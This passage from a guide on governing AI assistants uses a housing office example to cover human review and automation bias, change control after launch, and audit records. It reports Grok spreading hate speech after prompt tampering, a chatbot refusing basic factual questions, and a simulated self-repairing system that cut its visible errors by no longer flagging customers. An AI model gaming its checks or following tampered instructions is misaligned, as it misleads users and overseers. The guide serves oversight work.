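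Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured the recommended group 90% of the time. Under moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. Their preference for white candidates in high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

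The participants were not professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience did no better. Because the candidates were equally good, no single recommendation looked like a mistake. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing such a bias, so the organisation has to compare outcomes across many cases to look for it.

Reviewers also miss many factual errors, which should be easier to spot. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each one, a catch rate of 25–35%, which is close to the break-even rate in the housing example. The doctors sent 35–45%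 of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

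How often reviewers catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to find. One figure was correct because of a technical rule, and only 21% of the workers' judgments of it were right. A housing officer will probably notice "42 hours" typed for "24 hours", but may well miss a deadline that applies to a different kind of household.

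People also miss errors in human work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the organisers had inserted. A low catch rate therefore comes partly from the general difficulty of finding errors in other people's text, and not always from too much trust in AI.

### People with AI compared with either alone

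Many pilots compare staff who have AI with staff who don't. Those comparisons can't show whether the staff improve on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

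| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one study, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

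Most of these experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to search for and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and found 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The agents may have made mistakes that the small human checks did not catch, but the main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

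*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental data for applying the review formula to a language model with retrieval. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

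That is a clear gain for the physicians. Treating them as reviewers of CORA gives a less flattering picture, which follows from the paper's counts:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CORA's answers that were wrong | 92 of 736 | 12.5% |
| Of those, cases where the physician's final answer was right | 31 of 92 | 34% |
| CORA's right answers that the physician did not end up with | 67 of 644 | 10% |
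| Final answers that were wrong | 128 of 736 | 17% |

The physicians would have had to catch 73% of CORA's errors to break even. The questions were exam-style, which models answer well, and real patients provide information that such questions don't contain. Even so, a deployer should test the model alone, the staff alone and the two together on the same cases before assuming that review improves the answers.

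### Designing the reviewer's task

Showing the reviewer the source can make wrong answers more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The housing officer should see the full policy clause, with its date and exceptions, because a short quotation chosen by the model may leave out the part that proves its answer wrong.

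A warning about particular cases may work better than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a rating would help the office only if the rating models were also given the current policy.

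Psychologists have long known that people stick close to the first answer they see. This is a reason to have reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, but the evidence that doing so improves accuracy is weak. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. This difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

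This result makes sense when the model is stronger than the reviewer, because copying the model usually helps. The order matters more when the reviewer has information the model lacks, or when the organisation needs an independent check. The office's check would not be independent if the model saw the reviewer's answer first. In the trial, when doctors went first, the AI received their three diagnoses along with the case, and its own list contained all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The software should generate the model's answer before receiving the reviewer's.

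For high-stakes replies, the housing officer could read the tenant's message and the policy, enter a deadline, and only then see the draft. This takes one extra field on the screen. If the officer's deadline differs from the one in the draft, a second officer decides.

More time helps to some extent. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

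The effort required to disagree also affects how people review. Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and those workers rejected fewer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also replaced fewer correct figures with wrong ones. Bonus payments for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. An office that is mainly worried about missed errors should make rejecting a draft as easy as approving it, and let a colleague write the replacement.

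### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is a good example of dividing work between people and AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard or to AI-supported screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in the AI group sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support.

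| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. The difference in cancers found between screenings was not, but the results showed that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

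The radiologists examined the original image themselves, whereas a housing officer might only approve finished drafts, and the software directed more of the radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases. This fits a finding in *AutoAnalysis* that human-AI combinations did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the association may not be causal. The trial tested the triage and the decision support together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

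There are several reasons why the result may not carry over to text:

- Screening asks one question about each image, so a single risk score can rank the cases. A reply to a tenant can be wrong about the deadline, the tenant's circumstances or what to do next, and it can leave out something essential.
- Later tests and follow-up show whether a screening decision was right. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline may never complain, so the office has much less data for tuning a risk score.
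- The trial replaced some second readings, which saved work directly. Correcting a draft can take longer than writing a reply.

Studies of patient messages support the last point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt their workload was lighter. A later Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, covered in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

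AI support does not always improve detection, even in mammography. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes a study of 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, in which detection fell from 81% to 75% when radiologists had AI support. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so the AI had made them more cautious about calling women back. Workflow design and the mix of cases matter as much as the software's accuracy.

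### A safeguard or someone to blame

Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what the person can do. They compare this with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. A 2019 article by Elish discusses a related idea, the "moral crumple zone", in which a nearby person absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports a warning that clinicians, and even patients, could be blamed in this way.

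For example, an officer at the housing office might approve 200 drafts a day without seeing the relevant policy or having time to look it up. If a family then waits five days for heating, the record shows that the officer signed the reply. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that an officer's judgment can weaken while their formal authority stays the same, and that oversight should also enable the person affected to understand and question the decision.

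There is also good evidence that human review can work. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers probably had a large advantage over the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study, since someone who dictated a note knows what it should contain. A human reviewer can also hear an appeal, notice that a household does not fit the policy, and take responsibility for an exception.

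The critics are right about review that consists only of a signature, but the clinical notes show that review can be more than that. An organisation should be able to show that its reviewers had the evidence, time and authority to catch the errors it expected them to catch. If it can't, it should not count review as a safeguard, even where the law requires human oversight. It should also name a manager responsible for the workload and the screen design, so that the officer who approved the reply is not the only person held responsible for a missed error.

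### Measuring whether review works

**Override rate** is the share of drafts whose substance officers change. A low rate can mean the model is good or nobody is reading the drafts, so the office needs to compare the rate with an independent estimate of the model's errors. If an audit finds 10% of drafts wrong and officers change only 2%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. The office should count wording changes separately, because officers can edit nearly every draft for tone and still leave a wrong deadline in place.

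**Time per case** can show that review did not happen. An officer who approves a 300-word reply in five seconds has not checked it against the policy. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the officer did check it. The workers studied by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and took equally long whether their own judgment was right or wrong. The office should watch for falling times and for officers whose times never vary with the difficulty of the case.

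**Planted errors caught** measures the catch rate most directly. The office takes real drafts, adds mistakes like those it has seen in use, and mixes the altered drafts into the normal queue. It should tell officers that it plants errors, and the software must stop any planted error from reaching a tenant. The errors should include omissions and misapplied rules as well as wrong numbers, and the office should keep separate results for each type.

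Planted errors should also be rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists working without AI detected 81% of cancers in a test where half of the examinations contained one. Ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, had detected only 61% of the same cancers. The radiologists also raised far more false alarms in the test. Officers who expect an error in every second draft will likewise look harder than they do on a normal day.

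A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If officers catch 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The office also needs the spoil rate, which it can estimate by having a senior officer compare a random sample of drafts before and after review. With both rates and the model's current error rate, it can recalculate the break-even point after each model upgrade. If review falls short, the office can give officers the full policy or send them fewer, riskier cases, and then plant errors again.

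## Controlling changes after launch

Suppose the housing office has tested its assistant, planted errors in the review queue and approved the result. A month later, the assistant may answer the boiler question differently because several people inside and outside the office can change parts of its configuration, some without realising that they are changing the assistant.

### How answers change after approval

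| What changes | Who usually changes it | What can go wrong for the family with a newborn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The team that runs the assistant | A new line asking for short replies squeezes out the exception for babies |
| Documents | Policy staff, who may never have used the assistant | The index holds both the old policy and the new one, so the deadline varies |
| A default setting | The provider, or whoever maintains the software | With less reasoning, the model gives the general deadline and misses the exception |
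| The model | The provider, or the office's own managers | A prompt line that worked on the old model has no effect on the new one |
| Conversation history | Whoever maintains the software | The software drops the message that mentioned the baby |

The last row is the least obvious. A model keeps no memory between messages, so the software resends the earlier conversation each time. If the conversation is long, the software may cut or summarise older messages to save money. If the tenant mentioned the baby at the start and that detail is lost, the model will apply the three-day rule, and its input will contain nothing to indicate the mistake.

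Default settings matter because most people never change them. A model generally gives better answers with more reasoning effort, but it takes longer and costs more. When a provider changes the default effort level, the change affects every deployer that has not set its own.

An organisation can change its model for reasons unrelated to quality. The US State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 after President Trump directed agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's tools. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the switch also moved the cutoff for the chatbot's data back to May 2024. Staff who asked about anything after that date could have got a worse answer than before the switch.

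### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The API was unaffected, so testing the models through the API would not have revealed the problems.

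| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster resumption | A bug kept clearing it, so the tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

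The first change lowered the model's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so it accepted the trade-off and told users about it in the product. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic then restored the higher default.

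The second change contained a programming error. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually quickly.

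This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic staff using the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, so a ten-minute test that starts a fresh session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic added the word limits because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no drop. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of that size is easy to miss, even with the housing office's 400 test cases.

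Between 26 March and 7 April the first two changes were both in force, which made diagnosis harder because they affected different people. Someone who had set the effort to high by hand avoided the first change but could still be affected by the second, while someone who never left a session idle avoided the second but could still be affected by the first. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, but the bug remained until 10 April, and the word limits followed on 16 April. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that early reports were hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in feedback.

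Anthropic then announced several new controls:

- More staff will use exactly the version that the public uses.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and staff will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- An instruction written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the tool less capable will have a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release.
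- The automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. Given that context, Opus 4.7 found the history bug in a later trial, though Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic gave users much of the credit because some had sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. An office that offers tenants only a thumbs-down button won't get such examples.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process. The false replies went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation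 of the system prompt*, and xAI did not explain how the change got through.

Something similar had happened in February, when an employee told Grok, without asking anyone, to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Users spotted that instruction because they could read the prompt. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

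Less than two months later the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained, in a statement reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, that an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a set of discarded instructions to the bot's input. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

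xAI tested the bot's instructions separately and identified three that caused most of the harmful output. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them. One was not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone of the post the bot was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The bot therefore produced more hate speech when it replied in a thread full of it. xAI later told lawmakers, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider, that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

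Nearly all of this account comes from xAI, and outsiders can check little of it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which appeared before xAI's explanation, pointed to a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July. Both instructions may have contributed. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that xAI updated its published prompts by hand, and that the "tell it like it is" line xAI blamed was missing from their history. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it matches the text the model receives. Senators later asked xAI, in questions released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

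Grok's output attributed the May incident to a "rogue employee" who had altered its prompt. This explanation is not evidence, because a chatbot normally has no access to its configuration history and Grok may have been repeating posts on X.

### America.gov on its first two days

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that uses official federal sources to answer questions. It runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. Reporters soon found that its answers contradicted President Trump on several subjects, including who won the 2020 election.

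The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that when reporters asked again about the election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices that morning, refused in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening.

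At about 9:15 a.m. the next day, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). By the time the article appeared, it was answering Lotz too. On the same day, the chatbot declined a question about fraud in the 2020 election but still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

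The cause is not publicly known. The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) blames the White House, but the article gives no evidence that anyone there ordered a change. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about its guardrails. Experts who spoke to Lotz offered several explanations, and each would leave a different trace in the government's own records:

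| Possible cause | What it would explain | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the prompt or a filter | Sudden refusals during the event | The version history |
| The question is borderline, and chance decides | Different answers to different people | Repeated runs on one fixed configuration |
| Gemini and Grok treat the question differently | Different answers to different people | A log of which model answered |
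| The site reuses stored answers for up to two hours | Old answers that continue after a change | A log of which answers came from storage |

The timing makes an edit during the event plausible. But an edit that reached everyone at once would not explain why colleagues got different answers the next morning, so the edit was probably released gradually or was not the only cause.

### A procedure for releasing changes

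1. **Fix the versions in a release bundle.** The bundle is one numbered set of everything that goes live together: the prompt, the code that assembles the input, the document index, any adapter, the filters, the model version, the settings and the rules for human review. The office should set the reasoning effort itself instead of accepting the default, and use a dated model version if the provider offers one. It should also store the bundle's number with every answer.
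2. **Review each change.** Someone other than the editor should approve it, and the software should refuse to release anything without that approval. A rule that staff can bypass is not enough, as xAI found in May. The reviewer needs to see the complete text that the model will receive, since a reviewer who had read only Grok's main prompt in July would have missed the added instructions. Releasing one change at a time makes a fault much easier to trace.
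3. **Run a regression suite.** This is a fixed set of tests that checks whether things that used to work still do, using the statistics for paired comparisons described earlier. It should include long conversations and some that resume after an hour's break. Each reported fault should become a new test.
4. **Release to a small share of users.** The office might give the new bundle to 5% of tenants and compare their results with everyone else's over the same days. Each conversation should stay on one bundle from start to finish.
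5. **Repeat fixed questions every day.** The tests should go through the public website, as a tenant's question would, and should bypass any stored answers. They run even when the office has changed nothing, because they are its main way of noticing a change on the provider's side.
6. **Keep a tested way back.** The office should store the previous bundle complete and practise restoring it. It also needs a second model that has already passed the tests, because it can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn.

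A small release needs enough time to reveal rare faults. Suppose the office handles 200 conversations a day and releases a change to 5% of them, or 10 a day, and a fault spoils one in 50 of those. After five days, the chance that the fault has appeared is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reaching 95% takes about 150 conversations, or 15 days. The office could shorten the wait by widening the release to 20% after the first few days. Somebody also has to read the conversations to detect the fault.

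The alarm threshold for daily test questions should allow for ordinary variation in the answers. Suppose the assistant normally gives the right boiler deadline 97% of the time, and the office asks for it 20 times a day. An alarm set at four or more wrong answers a day would go off by chance about once a year. If accuracy fell to 70%, the alarm would have about an 89% chance of going off on the first day. Thirty such questions would produce about 30 false alarms a year. The office should therefore rerun the question after an alarm before alerting staff.

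If the office rolls back to last month's complete bundle because of a bad prompt, it may also bring back last month's repair policy. It should be able to restore the prompt and software separately from the documents, and it should test the earlier prompt and software with the current documents in advance.

### Letting a credit system change its instructions but not its weights

Some developers want AI systems to repair themselves. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, October 2026), a proposal for banks, would let a credit system built from language-model agents do this by changing its instructions, its use of tools and the way it combines its standard checks, but not the model's weights.

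A supervisor can review an edit to an instruction more easily than an update to the model's weights. The edit has old and new wording to compare, a stated reason, a test result and an obvious way to undo it. A weight update changes millions of numbers at once, and nobody can break it down into named changes.

Each proposed edit has to pass an automatic gate, which tries it on past cases. If the edit corrects *b* cases and spoils *c*, out of *n* on which that kind of error is possible, it must satisfy

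(*b* − *c*) / *n* − 1.96 × standard error > 0

and it must spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases that the system previously got right. The gate records its decision in a tamper-evident log before the edit goes live.

Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of compliance alerts, where the system decides which customers to flag based on who owns them. The simulation used no language model. A fixed rule with some random error stood in for the system, and a random search proposed the edits, so the results concern the gate and not the quality of a model's proposals. Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals. None increased errors on held-out cases, but this is a weak test because those cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule.

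Without the gate, the system kept any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation checked every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so they saw the false alarms but few of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was therefore to stop flagging people. A housing office that judges changes by complaints has the same weakness.

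The gate also works only if its expected answers are up to date. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. Someone has to write down the new rule and relabel the old cases before the system can adapt. Likewise, if the housing office's regression suite still lists "five working days" as the correct answer, it will block the change that the new policy requires.

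Akhtyamov admits that, under this limit, the system cannot learn anything that instructions and combinations of checks can't express, and that engineers must still handle any task the base model cannot do. Fixing the weights also restricts only the bank. The provider can still change a hosted model, and the same instructions can then produce different behaviour.

### Speed of repair and delay for approval

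While a team waits for approval, the fault continues. Akhtyamov's simulation estimates the effect of this delay for three kinds of rule change. The table shows the extra errors that built up compared with making the correct change immediately, averaged over 10 runs at medium severity.

| Response | Ownership threshold raised | Some alert types dropped | Ownership calculated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
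| No repair | 498 | 780 | 498 |
| Correct manual repair after 2,000 cases | 295 | 455 | 293 |
| Automatic repair without the gate | 139 | 940 | 1,126 |
| Automatic repair with the gate | 82 | 236 | 228 |

Automatic repair without the gate did better than the slow manual repair for one of the three changes, and worse than leaving the fault alone for the other two. Gated repair did best for all three, but the delay of 2,000 cases is an assumption, and the simulation includes no time for a person to approve each edit. The gate can also be too strict. In the most severe version of the third change, it blocked the correct repair in half of the runs, and the gated system accumulated 500 errors, compared with 408 for the manual one. Raising the limit on previously correct cases that a repair may spoil from 0.5% to 1% fixed this.

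Delaying a change is useful only if somebody learns something during the delay. The Claude Code word limits were tested for weeks and still caused harm, because the tests did not include the evaluation that would have shown it. Running a broader test suite overnight would have been faster and safer.

The office can also set different rules for rollbacks and new changes. Restoring a bundle that has already passed its tests is low-risk, so the officer on duty should be able to do it alone, at any hour, and explain it afterwards. The same goes for switching the assistant off and showing a telephone number. This permission should not extend to adding a new prompt line, even in an emergency. Suppose a fault produces 20 wrong deadlines a day and testing a fix takes two days. The assistant gives 40 wrong answers in the meantime. An untested fix with a 10% chance of causing a new fault that produces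 50 wrong answers a day for a week would add 35 on average, which is nearly as many. A five-minute rollback avoids most of the wrong answers in either case.

Sometimes there is no good earlier version to restore. In July 2025, users found that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, although its prompt did not tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt within days and said it would fix the model itself later. A quick patch like this is reasonable if, before release, a second person checks it and the team runs at least its most serious test cases. The patch should also have an expiry date, by which someone must run the full test suite and either approve the patch properly or remove it.

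## Writing a configuration record that an auditor can use

An office can return to an earlier bundle only if it knows exactly what that bundle contained. An auditor needs to know this too, often months later, when the staff who chose its contents may have left. The auditor may be a colleague from another department, an outside firm or a regulator.

Suppose a tenant complains that the assistant told her to wait three working days for a boiler repair, although she had mentioned her newborn. The auditor has five questions:

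1. What was running when the assistant produced the reply?
2. Why had the office set it up that way?
3. Who approved it?
4. How did the office test it?
5. Can anyone reproduce the reply?

A configuration record should cover the first four for one release bundle. The last also requires a log of individual replies.

### Why a model card is not enough

A model card is a short document in which a provider describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations at release. It can help an office choose a model, but the provider writes it without knowing the office's prompt, documents or review rules. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) points out that prompts in public bodies often pass informally between teams, contractors and vendors. People who see only the output may then mistake a prompt writer's assumption for a property of the model.

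The office could write a card for its own system, but Ojewale and colleagues note that such documents are snapshots. A card from September would not show that someone changed the search settings in November.

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate audits of the provider's governance, of the model before release and of each application built on it, with each audit using the findings of the others. A model card is evidence for the model audit. If the card lists a weakness in Vietnamese, for example, the housing office's auditor can ask whether the office tested in Vietnamese, but will not find the answer in the card.

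### The record, field by field

Each part of the bundle needs its own entry with an exact version, since "the latest prompt" will mean something else next month. For anything stored as a file, the office can add a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so an auditor can check that a saved file is the one listed in the record. The office also has to keep the file itself, because a hash cannot restore a lost file.

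| Part | What identifies the version | Details that are easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated model name, or a hash of downloaded weights | Access channel, provider documents consulted, retirement date |
| Prompts | Full text and hash | Sample replies, the code that assembles the input, the rule for shortening long conversations |
| Retrieval | Index number, with a hash for each document | Passage length, embedding model, search method, number of passages, update schedule |
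| Safety tuning and filters | Filter version and threshold | Stock reply, whether the filter acts on the question or the draft, any known provider filter |
| Adapter and training data | Hashes of the adapter and the training set | Base model, training settings, random seed, permission to use the data |
| Runtime settings | A saved settings file | Reasoning effort, defaults the office accepted, how long the site reuses stored answers |
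| Review rules | A numbered version of the rules | What the officer's screen shows, who may overrule a draft, cases per officer |

Every entry should also include:

- **An owner.** A vendor may maintain the filter, but somebody at the office should still be responsible for it.
- **A reason.** "To improve performance" gives an auditor nothing to check. "Officers were rewriting four drafts in ten for tone" does.
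- **A test result.** This means the number of cases and runs, the change from the previous bundle with its interval, and a link to the individual results.
- **Known limits.** These are the failures that the office found and accepted, and the situations it did not test.
- **An approval.** The entry should show who approved the part, when, for which users and on what conditions. If the office skipped a normal step in an emergency, Ojewale and colleagues would have it record a waiver with a reason and a time limit.

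An empty field is ambiguous, so the office should write "no adapter", "not tested" or "provider does not disclose this". The parts interact, so the record should include a test result for the complete bundle as well as for each part.

### An event log, a fixed baseline or a set of layers

Three proposals from 2026 organise this information differently. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a log in which every event gets a new line and nobody edits the old ones. Software writes some lines, for example when a setting changes, while people record approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements, such as that the office has the right to use its training data). All the lines share a set of identifiers, so an auditor can pick out one deployment and see whether approval came before or after release.

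Each line also contains a hash that depends on the line before it:

*h*ₙ = H( *e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁ )

where *e*ₙ is the *n*th event, *h*ₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes the date of the third event, its stored hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to the fourth.

Someone who controls the whole file can still defeat this protection by changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, or by deleting the newest lines, which leaves a shorter chain that passes the check. The office can guard against both by sending the latest hash to the council's internal auditors every day. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services for a similar purpose. Neither method can reveal an event that nobody logged.

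*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026), a proposal from the consultancy PwC, starts from the complete configuration instead of the event. It is designed for systems in which models plan steps and use software tools. Every prompt, tool, model and policy has numbered revisions that never change, so an edit creates a new one. A release baseline lists the exact revision of every part, much like the release bundle described earlier. The record of each run identifies the revisions it used.

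The proposal also maps which parts depend on which. When someone changes a part, the software flags everything that depends on it, directly or through other parts, for reassessment. In a test configuration with 13 parts, checking only direct links found six of the nine affected parts, while following indirect links too found all nine. If the housing office changed its embedding model, the software would flag the index, and then the tests of whether the assistant abstains when the policy is missing. Missing evidence has its own status, so an untested part does not appear faulty.

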